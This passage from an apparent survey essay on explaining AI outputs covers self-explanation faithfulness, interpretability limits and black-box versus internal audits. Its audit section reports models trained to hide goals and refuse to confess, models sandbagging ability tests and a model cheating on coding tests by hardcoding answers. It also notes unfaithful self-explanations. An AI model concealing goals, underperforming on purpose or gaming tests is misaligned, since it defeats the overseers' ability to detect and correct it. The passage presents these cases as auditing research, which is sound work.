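| Missing fact vs unrelated sentence, unmentioned option | 17 vs 6 | 0.24 | 22 vs 5 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated sentence, rejected vs unmentioned option | 19 vs 9 | 0.35 | 36 vs 9 | 0.0008 |

With four options, adding the missing fact to the rejected option changed the model's choice more often than adding the unrelated sentence, but the net difference was 18 cases out of about 380, or 5 percentage points. The comparison Rastogi designed the experiment to make, at the unmentioned option when there were four, was not significant. The clearest result, which has nothing to do with the stated reason, is that with six options an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option, perhaps because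 that option was already the model's second choice.

The missing facts also read more naturally in the profiles than the unrelated sentences did. In the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness, the first effect in the table weakened and was no longer significant. The experiment therefore gives limited evidence that stated reasons affect these small models' choices. It gives better evidence that the reasons are often wrong, since about 32% of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked a fact it contained.

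A true reason can also fail this kind of test if a second reason is enough for the same decision, as with the two sentences about the closed road. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how this affects people who act on explanations. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal, but Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, mentioned only the assets. A family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

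Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. The models were explaining decisions made by separate systems with known rules, so software could check exactly whether changing the cited facts could reverse a decision. Some refusals had several causes. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for these refusals, 37% cited only facts that could not reverse the refusal, however the person changed them. The strongest models usually did better, and 92% to 99% of their explanations cited facts that could reverse the decision if changed. Weaker models did better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

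Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations partly by whether they help people act, and the housing test is one way to do that. But they accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so usefulness cannot replace faithfulness.

A more direct approach is to ask the model which change to the input would alter its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often propose edits that do change their decisions. One style of prompting made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the proposed edits were smaller and agreed better with human reasoning but were less likely to change the model's decision.

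### Attribution scores in words

The prediction test can also compare self-explanations with attribution scores, once the scores are put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this with MExGen, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues had compared with self-explanations by deleting text. Three models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

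| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen's top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| MExGen's top word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| MExGen's top evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The sentence MExGen ranked highest was much more useful than a reason the model gave after answering, but less useful than the model's step-by-step reasoning. Rewriting the evidence to read more smoothly removed most of its value. Hong and Roth's earlier study of yes-or-no questions found no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning and reasons given after answering, so the ranking probably depends on the task.

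Chain of thought may do well here partly because it reveals facts about the passage. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning given to GPT-5 mini already includes the fact that the passage does not mention such an office. That is enough to predict that the model will decline to answer, but it reveals little about how the model reached its first answer.

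### Describing the difference between two sets of outputs

An observer can describe a model's style from its outputs alone. Sun and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognise models from their text, also had language models describe each model's style. ChatGPT was described as detailed and in-depth, and Claude as concise and direct. Such descriptions are easy to write and can sound right after a few examples, so they should be tested on outputs the describer has not seen.

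An early system of this kind, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), compares two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as friendliness or formality. For each trait, two other models judge which answer in each new pair shows more of it, scoring +1 for model A, −1 for model B and 0 for a tie. If a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, it counts as a tie. The system drops a trait if the judges disagree too often or if the average score is close to zero. It then looks for new traits in the pairs it still gets wrong.

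For Llama-3-70B and other chat models such as GPT-4, the traits VibeCheck found identified which model wrote which answer in new pairs with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted which answer people preferred with 61% accuracy. In a separate comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had listed. It missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts, which is hard to notice from style alone.

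*VERBA* (2025) uses a more demanding test. An evaluator reads a description of how two models differ, sees an input and the first model's output, and predicts the second model's output. *VERBA* scores cases where the models agree separately from cases where they disagree, because a description could otherwise do well just by implying that the models are nearly identical.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tested descriptions of a difference whose cause was known. They ran one Gemini model with and without a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. A language model read about 20 pairs of responses on one topic and described how the two versions differed. A second language model was given the description and a single new response, but not told which version had produced it. It scored how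 well the response matched each side of the description. They measured success by AUC, the probability that these scores correctly order two random responses, one from each version. Chance is 0.5.

For each of 36 personas, the researchers used prompts on 35 topics unrelated to it. Almost every topic produced a description that passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.94 on new responses about the same topic and 0.88 on responses about other topics. About 65% of topics produced a description that matched the hidden persona. The other descriptions usually gave a related but vaguer trait, but their average AUC was 0.90. A description can therefore distinguish the outputs well without identifying the instruction that caused the difference.

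The method also found side effects. After researchers changed ten facts stored in a Llama model, the descriptions included its tendency to drift into talking about Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the changed facts was about Tirana, Albania's capital. However, for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed the test on prompts about personality and values, but about ten of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects.

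This approach could help explain the "motorway" summary if the user has access to the same model without the website's system prompt. The user could collect summaries of the same reports from the website and from the model alone, then test a description of the difference, such as "replaces local names with general terms", on new reports. If the description fit the new reports too, it would support the idea that the system prompt contains an instruction about foreign readers, but an instruction to use plain language might produce the same difference.

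### What people notice in generated images

People can also explain why they think an image is AI-generated. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 participants a set of 52 generated pictures. For each picture, participants marked one or two points that looked artificial and explained their choice in writing. In pictures of people, they marked the person about 70% of the time, usually on the face or hands. Some wrote about visual quality, such as strange textures or lighting, and others about content, such as impossible anatomy, unreadable writing or a famous person behaving out of character.

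The researchers compared these marks with explanations of four detectors, programs trained to tell generated pictures from photographs. They applied 16 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to highlight the regions that each detector seemed to rely on. They then turned the participants' marks into a map H of the same size as the highlighted map M and measured

similarity = Σ HᵢMᵢ / (‖H‖ ‖M‖)

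where i runs over the pixels. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap.

Agreement was moderate at best. The highest average similarity was 0.47 for marks with comments about visual quality and 0.46 for marks with comments about content. Among narrower kinds of comment, it ranged from 0.18 for unnatural backgrounds to 0.43 for famous people. Each figure is the best result from any combination of detector and explanation method, so a typical combination agreed less.

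Even 0.47 is a modest score. If the participants' marks evenly covered a fifth of a picture, a map that highlighted the whole picture equally would score √0.2, or about 0.45. Agreement was higher for pictures without people, perhaps because people notice faces and hands whether or not the detector uses them.

Poletti and colleagues present their comparison as a measure of plausibility. They assume, based on earlier work, that the explanation methods are faithful, which is optimistic given the known problems with LIME and SHAP. A low score could mean that people and detectors rely on different evidence, or that the highlighted map misrepresents the detector. In either case, the maps explain the detector's decision to call a picture artificial, not the generator's errors, such as a hand with six fingers.

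### Prediction without inside knowledge

If self-explanations drew on knowledge that only the model has, they should help observers more than an outsider's explanations do. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five model families, by an average of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain depending on the family, and Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But even for GPT-5 models, where the difference was largest, outsiders' explanations produced a normalised gain of 31.7%, almost nine tenths of the 35.9% produced by the models' own.

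The remaining advantage does not have to come from introspection. A model that has learned to associate chest pain with heart disease may use that association both to diagnose patients and to explain diagnoses. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than an outsider's explanations would, even if it had no access to how it made any particular diagnosis.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from the same 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The question is still open, because an earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction when the only edits were to planted hints.

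An explanation that passes the prediction test carries information about the model's behaviour, however it was produced. Suppose the model says it wrote "motorway" because readers abroad may not know the M54, and from this a user correctly predicts that it will also replace "the A5" with "a main road". The user has then learned something true about how the model writes summaries, even if the model made up the reason afterwards. A person who had read enough of the model's summaries could have given the same reason, and it would have passed the same test.

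## What outputs can and cannot show about internal computation

Many staircases have a light with two switches, one on each floor, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a sealed box controls the light, and a visitor wants to know how the box works. It could use design A, which checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turns on the light if at least one is up but not both. Or it could use design B, which checks whether only the lower switch is up and whether only the upper switch is up, and turns on the light in either case.

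| Switches up | A: at least one? | A: both? | B: only lower? | B: only upper? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | no | off |
| lower | yes | no | yes | no | on |
| upper | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| both | yes | yes | no | no | off |

The visitor can try all four switch settings and learn everything about how the box behaves. But the light is the same under both designs in every setting, so the visitor can't tell which design is in the box, even by repeating the trials. Looking inside would show which one it is, because when both switches are up, both of design A's checks give "yes" and both of design B's give "no".

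The trials do rule out some designs. For example, the box can't be ignoring the upper switch. It also can't be adding up a fixed weight for each raised switch and turning on the light when the total exceeds a threshold. The light is off when no switch is up, so the threshold is at least zero. Each weight alone exceeds it, so the two together must too, and the light would stay on with both switches up.

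Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about the mechanisms of language models. One of their examples is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs. Children who pass such tests probably reason about beliefs, but a model may have learned patterns from similar stories in its training data. Ullman then changed small details of the stories, which still required reasoning about a false belief, and the model did significantly worse. This is evidence against the view that the model passed the original tests by reasoning about beliefs, but it doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability, since people also make mistakes at things they can do.

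### How many trials a claim about mechanism needs

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu et al., 2026) works out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism and how many trials it takes. In the paper, a system's mechanism, θ, is the rule by which its current state produces its next state. The experimenter chooses actions, such as setting an input or overwriting a component, and records what happens. A "certificate" is a procedure that decides when the evidence is good enough to assert the claim. It has level α if it asserts a false claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs.

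Everything then depends on one quantity, the information distance:

D\*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a, and P_θ^a is the distribution of outcomes of that action under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a trial favours θ over θ′, on average, when θ is true. D\* is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from θ, when the trials are divided among actions to make that evidence as large as possible.

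A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. Suppose the experimenter can read one component, which is active 90% of the time under the true mechanism and 50% of the time under the closest false one. Then D\* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With α at 5%, the experiment needs at least eight or nine trials. If the component is active 60% of the time under the true mechanism, D\* falls to 0.02 and the minimum rises to about 150.

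If the component is active equally often under the true mechanism and the false one, D\* is zero and no number of trials is enough. The data look the same under both mechanisms, so an investigator following any procedure will assert the claim equally often whether it is true or false. If the procedure limits assertions of a false claim to 5% of the time, the investigator will also assert a true claim at most 5% of the time. For someone who can only work the switches and watch the light, D\* is zero for the claim that the staircase box uses design A.

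He and his colleagues built a less obvious pair of systems. One is a network of four units, each of which reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and get this right between 78% and 85% of the time. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In the network, the input's value reaches the output along three routes, and each other unit's starting value reaches it along two. Pairs of copies cancel because the units only register whether a count is odd or even. This leaves one copy of the input, so the output tends to repeat it. The error rates imply that the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both systems.

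At that delay, inputs and outputs give no evidence about which system is running, even though only one has feedback between its units. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network (one with feedback) has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at any single delay the experimenter chooses. The match holds only at that delay, so reading the output at another moment might distinguish the two. A user who can ask a language model anything is less restricted than an experimenter limited to one delay. Knowledge from elsewhere can also help by excluding some false mechanisms in advance. In one of their tests, knowing the wiring reduced the number of observations needed from 7.5 million to about 260,000.

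### One head or five

Real language models can also do the same task in different ways. He et al. examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the answer is "Mary". The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the answer. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a matching sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model then preferred "John", those heads had carried the answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the replacement switched the model's preference on more than 90% of prompts.

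In one run, the model was 99% accurate and a single head was sufficient. In another, the model was 97% accurate and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. A check of every head and every pair confirmed that the second model needed at least three heads, but the search could have missed a sufficient set of three or four.

The internal arrangement also changed during training. In the run that the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An outsider monitoring accuracy on this task would have seen little sign of the change. The same could happen when a company updates a model without announcing it.

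A classifier might tell these two models apart slightly better than chance, as with other models that differ only in their seed. But a slight preference for certain words does not show how many attention heads carry a name.

Even with full access, establishing claims about heads can take many trials. If a set of heads works on 92% of prompts, showing that it works on more than 90% takes at least about 1,300 trials by the formula above. If it works on 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. When He and colleagues instead judged claims only by the success rate on 100 prompts, they endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

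### Experiments on the input

Changing a prompt is an experiment, just as changing an attention head is. Millière and Buckner use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. So repeated runs with and without "the M54" can show that the road's name was one of the causes of "motorway", just as a drug trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how.

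Many practical questions are about behavior. A newspaper may want to know whether the summaries will keep road numbers, or whether they change when the report names a different town. Running the model on a good sample of reports answers such questions directly. Working from a complete map of the attention heads would be slower and less reliable.

A user can also use outputs to test ideas about mechanism, provided the ideas predict different outputs. If the user thinks the model wrote "motorway" because it had stored the fact that the M54 is one, they could invent a road, the M999, and put it in the report. If the model still writes "motorway", it does not need a stored fact about that road. It may be using a rule about the letter M, or the report's mention of junctions, which a second experiment could remove. But the model might use the rule for the invented road and a stored fact for the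 real one. Both would produce "motorway" for the M54, so the outputs cannot show whether the model used the rule, the stored fact or both.

### Addition by two routes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's own account with its internal activity. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how the answer formed. One pathway produced a rough estimate of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, which the researchers had not found in its internal activity.

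Anthropic suggests that its model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If the model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, that account would still help an observer predict its answer, because carrying the one correctly also gives 95. Even a mistake might not reveal which method the model used. An answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry or from combining a low estimate with the correct last digit.

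In another case, the internal evidence supported the model's written working for the square root of 0.64. The working included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal features, or patterns of activity, that represented this step. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily compute, its written working sometimes described a calculation of which they found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to it. All three written solutions could look equally plausible to a user.

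The evidence is strongest where the researchers changed an internal step. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It might have memorised that answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The tracing suggested the second route. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which would not be expected if the model had simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

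Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the model in the cosine example may have done a calculation that the method missed. Anthropic also says that the tools may introduce patterns that are not in the model. At the time, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work.

### Audits with and without access

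This problem is harder for auditors when a model has learned to conceal something. In 2025 researchers trained a version of Claude to appease the biases of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but according to Anthropic, the researchers used interpretability methods to find features that represented it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its goal discovered it. Four teams are too few to separate the value of any tool or kind of access from differences in the teams' skill. In another 2025 audit, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests.

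Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, which made a much larger comparison possible. One behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another was to subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behavior.

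With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box ones:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The model continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| The model continues many replies whose first words the auditor chose | 51.6% |

In each case, a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the auditing agent had to write its own inputs, the same three kinds of access raised its success rate to at most 35.0%. Success therefore depended more on how the agent used its access than on having it.

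Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained more effectively not to confess. The agent often had useful evidence and failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The internal tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

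This is a success for black-box methods, but the agent only had to name a behavior, which shows in outputs once someone finds the right input. The result does not conflict with the two networks that behaved identically, because the question there was how each network produced its output. A more capable agent might also make better use of the internal tools. The lesson is more limited for customers of closed services, because chat services may not let users choose the first words of a reply or leave the chat format, and because the researchers deliberately trained each behavior into the model, which may make it easier to find than one that arose by accident.

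### Controls for evidence from inside

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also be misled, in ways specific to that access. Barez and colleagues describe growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims about whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer.

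Eftekharizadeh gave models' answers a known cause by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded a certain wrong option was correct. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The process that wrote the explanation may never have used the information about the expert, or it may have used it without mentioning it, and the transcripts do not show which.

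Researchers who look inside usually offer one of three kinds of evidence. They find a few components that account for most of an effect, they move activations from one run into another and see the output change, or they find a direction in the model's activations from which they can read the variable. Each result can have an innocent explanation. A component may matter for fluent writing in general, for example, and almost any foreign activation may disturb the output. The proposed standard therefore requires a matched control:

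specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Δ(I_C) is the effect of an intervention meant to act on the variable, which here is the option the expert named. Δ(I₀) is the effect of an intervention that is as similar as possible to the first but carries no information about that variable. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence.

| Finding | Control |
|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Components of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance |
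| Activations moved from the answer to the explanation change the output | Activations from a run in which the expert named a different option, or from a neutral run |
| A direction in the activations reveals the option | A direction found in the same way after shuffling the labels |

In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the named option very well (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along it had the largest effect in the study, clearly larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the expert had named. None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which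 could also explain the result.

Under this standard, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established". The expert's opinion might still influence the explanation by a route the experiment did not test. Establishing the claim requires a passed control, and the intervention and the control must also be comparable in size.

The same reasoning applies to experiments on prompts. Suppose replacing "the M54" in a prompt lowers the rate of "motorway" in the outputs from 90% to 40%, while replacing an irrelevant name of similar length lowers it to 80%. Any small edit could account for 10 of the 50 percentage points, so the effect specific to the road's name is closer to 40 points.

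*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives another example of a control that is too weak. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. That difference is not enough to show that the selected neurons hold facts about capitals. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. They supplied something the model needed for any answer of this type, with no sign that it was knowledge about the city in question.

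### More than one explanation inside

Even well-controlled internal experiments can leave several explanations that fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each produced all the correct outputs with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

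They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing an internal value had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, at a total of 159 locations. Larger networks generally had more explanations, though training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number.

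Méloux and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that one recording separates two systems in about 17 trials. In that experiment, the experimenter had two specific systems to choose between, and a single unit behaved differently in each. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation among all the possible ones. Internal access can decide between stated explanations without showing that the chosen one is the only one that fits.

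Yavuz found something similar in three larger language models, using two-step questions such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the hero usually changed the model's answer to the intermediate one, in this case Simba. For the *Lion King* question, four of the 12 were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. A report that "these 12 neurons" produced the answer would therefore be misleading, although the experiment was sound.

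Some of this variety is harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. If someone only wants to know what step the model performs, it may not matter which of the equivalent circuits a search returns. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control the model. The differences do matter if the rival explanations describe different algorithms, as designs A and B do.

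*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims about a model's internals. For example, a study that replaces activations usually assumes that the replacement does not switch on a pathway the model would not otherwise have used. If it does, the experiment shows something the model can do, but not necessarily what it did when it produced the original output.

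### The dispute over black-box audits

Outsiders' level of access is also a policy question. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system will miss important problems. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so their results depend on which ones they think of. They also cannot study parts of the system separately, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behavior on them without fixing the underlying fault.

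Casper and colleagues' most fundamental argument is that queries can prove that a model has a fault, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that it has none. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Queries can reveal cases where it does, but cannot show that it never does. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers if they could establish that its activations contain no information about the user's politics. That is hard in practice, because a program that searches the activations may miss information stored in a form it wasn't designed to detect.

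They also recommend access to documents, training data and records of how a developer built and deployed a system. For some questions about a particular output, such access would help more than access to the weights. For example, a hidden instruction to avoid road numbers would appear in the system prompt, so nobody would need to search for it among billions of activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit and is sometimes enough. Training data and design documents do not determine how the finished model behaves, because the same data and design can produce different models. Queries test the system people use, work for any type of model, and reveal fewer trade secrets.

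The main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.67, whatever happens inside the tool. An auditor with suitable data on applicants can calculate this ratio from outputs. According to the paper, there is no clear need for stronger access, because the law concerns outcomes and not the process behind them.

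The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor who sends 300 requests drawn at random from normal use and finds no failure can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. This inference requires random sampling from a stated population of requests. It provides almost no evidence about a fault that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the kind of failure that worries Casper and colleagues.

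*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also warns that if an audit starts by presuming that a system complies with the rules, failing to find a violation is not statistically significant evidence that it complies. The paper accepts that internal access can be more informative about how to fix a fault, and that an audit of average rates would not necessarily reveal whether the system made a mistake in one particular case. Someone who asks about the word "motorway" is asking about one such case, so the selection rates in a bias audit would not help them, although they can still run experiments on that prompt.

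### Matching the evidence to the claim

People who explain an output often move from one kind of claim to another without new evidence. They may show that deleting "M54" from the prompt removes the word "motorway" from the output, then conclude that the model retrieved a stored fact about the road. Or they may find a prompt that recreates a picture, then conclude that someone used that prompt to make the original. The table shows what each kind of claim requires.

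| Claim | Evidence it needs | Access it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This part of the input mattered | Repeated runs with the part present, removed or replaced, and a similar change elsewhere as a control | Queries to the same generator | How the model used the part, and whether something else would have had the same effect |
| This prompt could have produced the output | Several new outputs from the prompt that resemble the original about as closely as they resemble one another | Queries to the generator | Whether anyone used the prompt, which a saved copy or a server log could show |
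| This model made the output | A fingerprint that separates the model from its close relatives on similar material, in a test that can answer "none of these" | Sample outputs from the candidate models | The prompt, later editing by a person, and models that nobody tested |
| The model used this algorithm | A change to an internal step that has the effect the algorithm predicts, beyond a matched control and against stated rivals | Weights and activations | Other algorithms that predict the same results |
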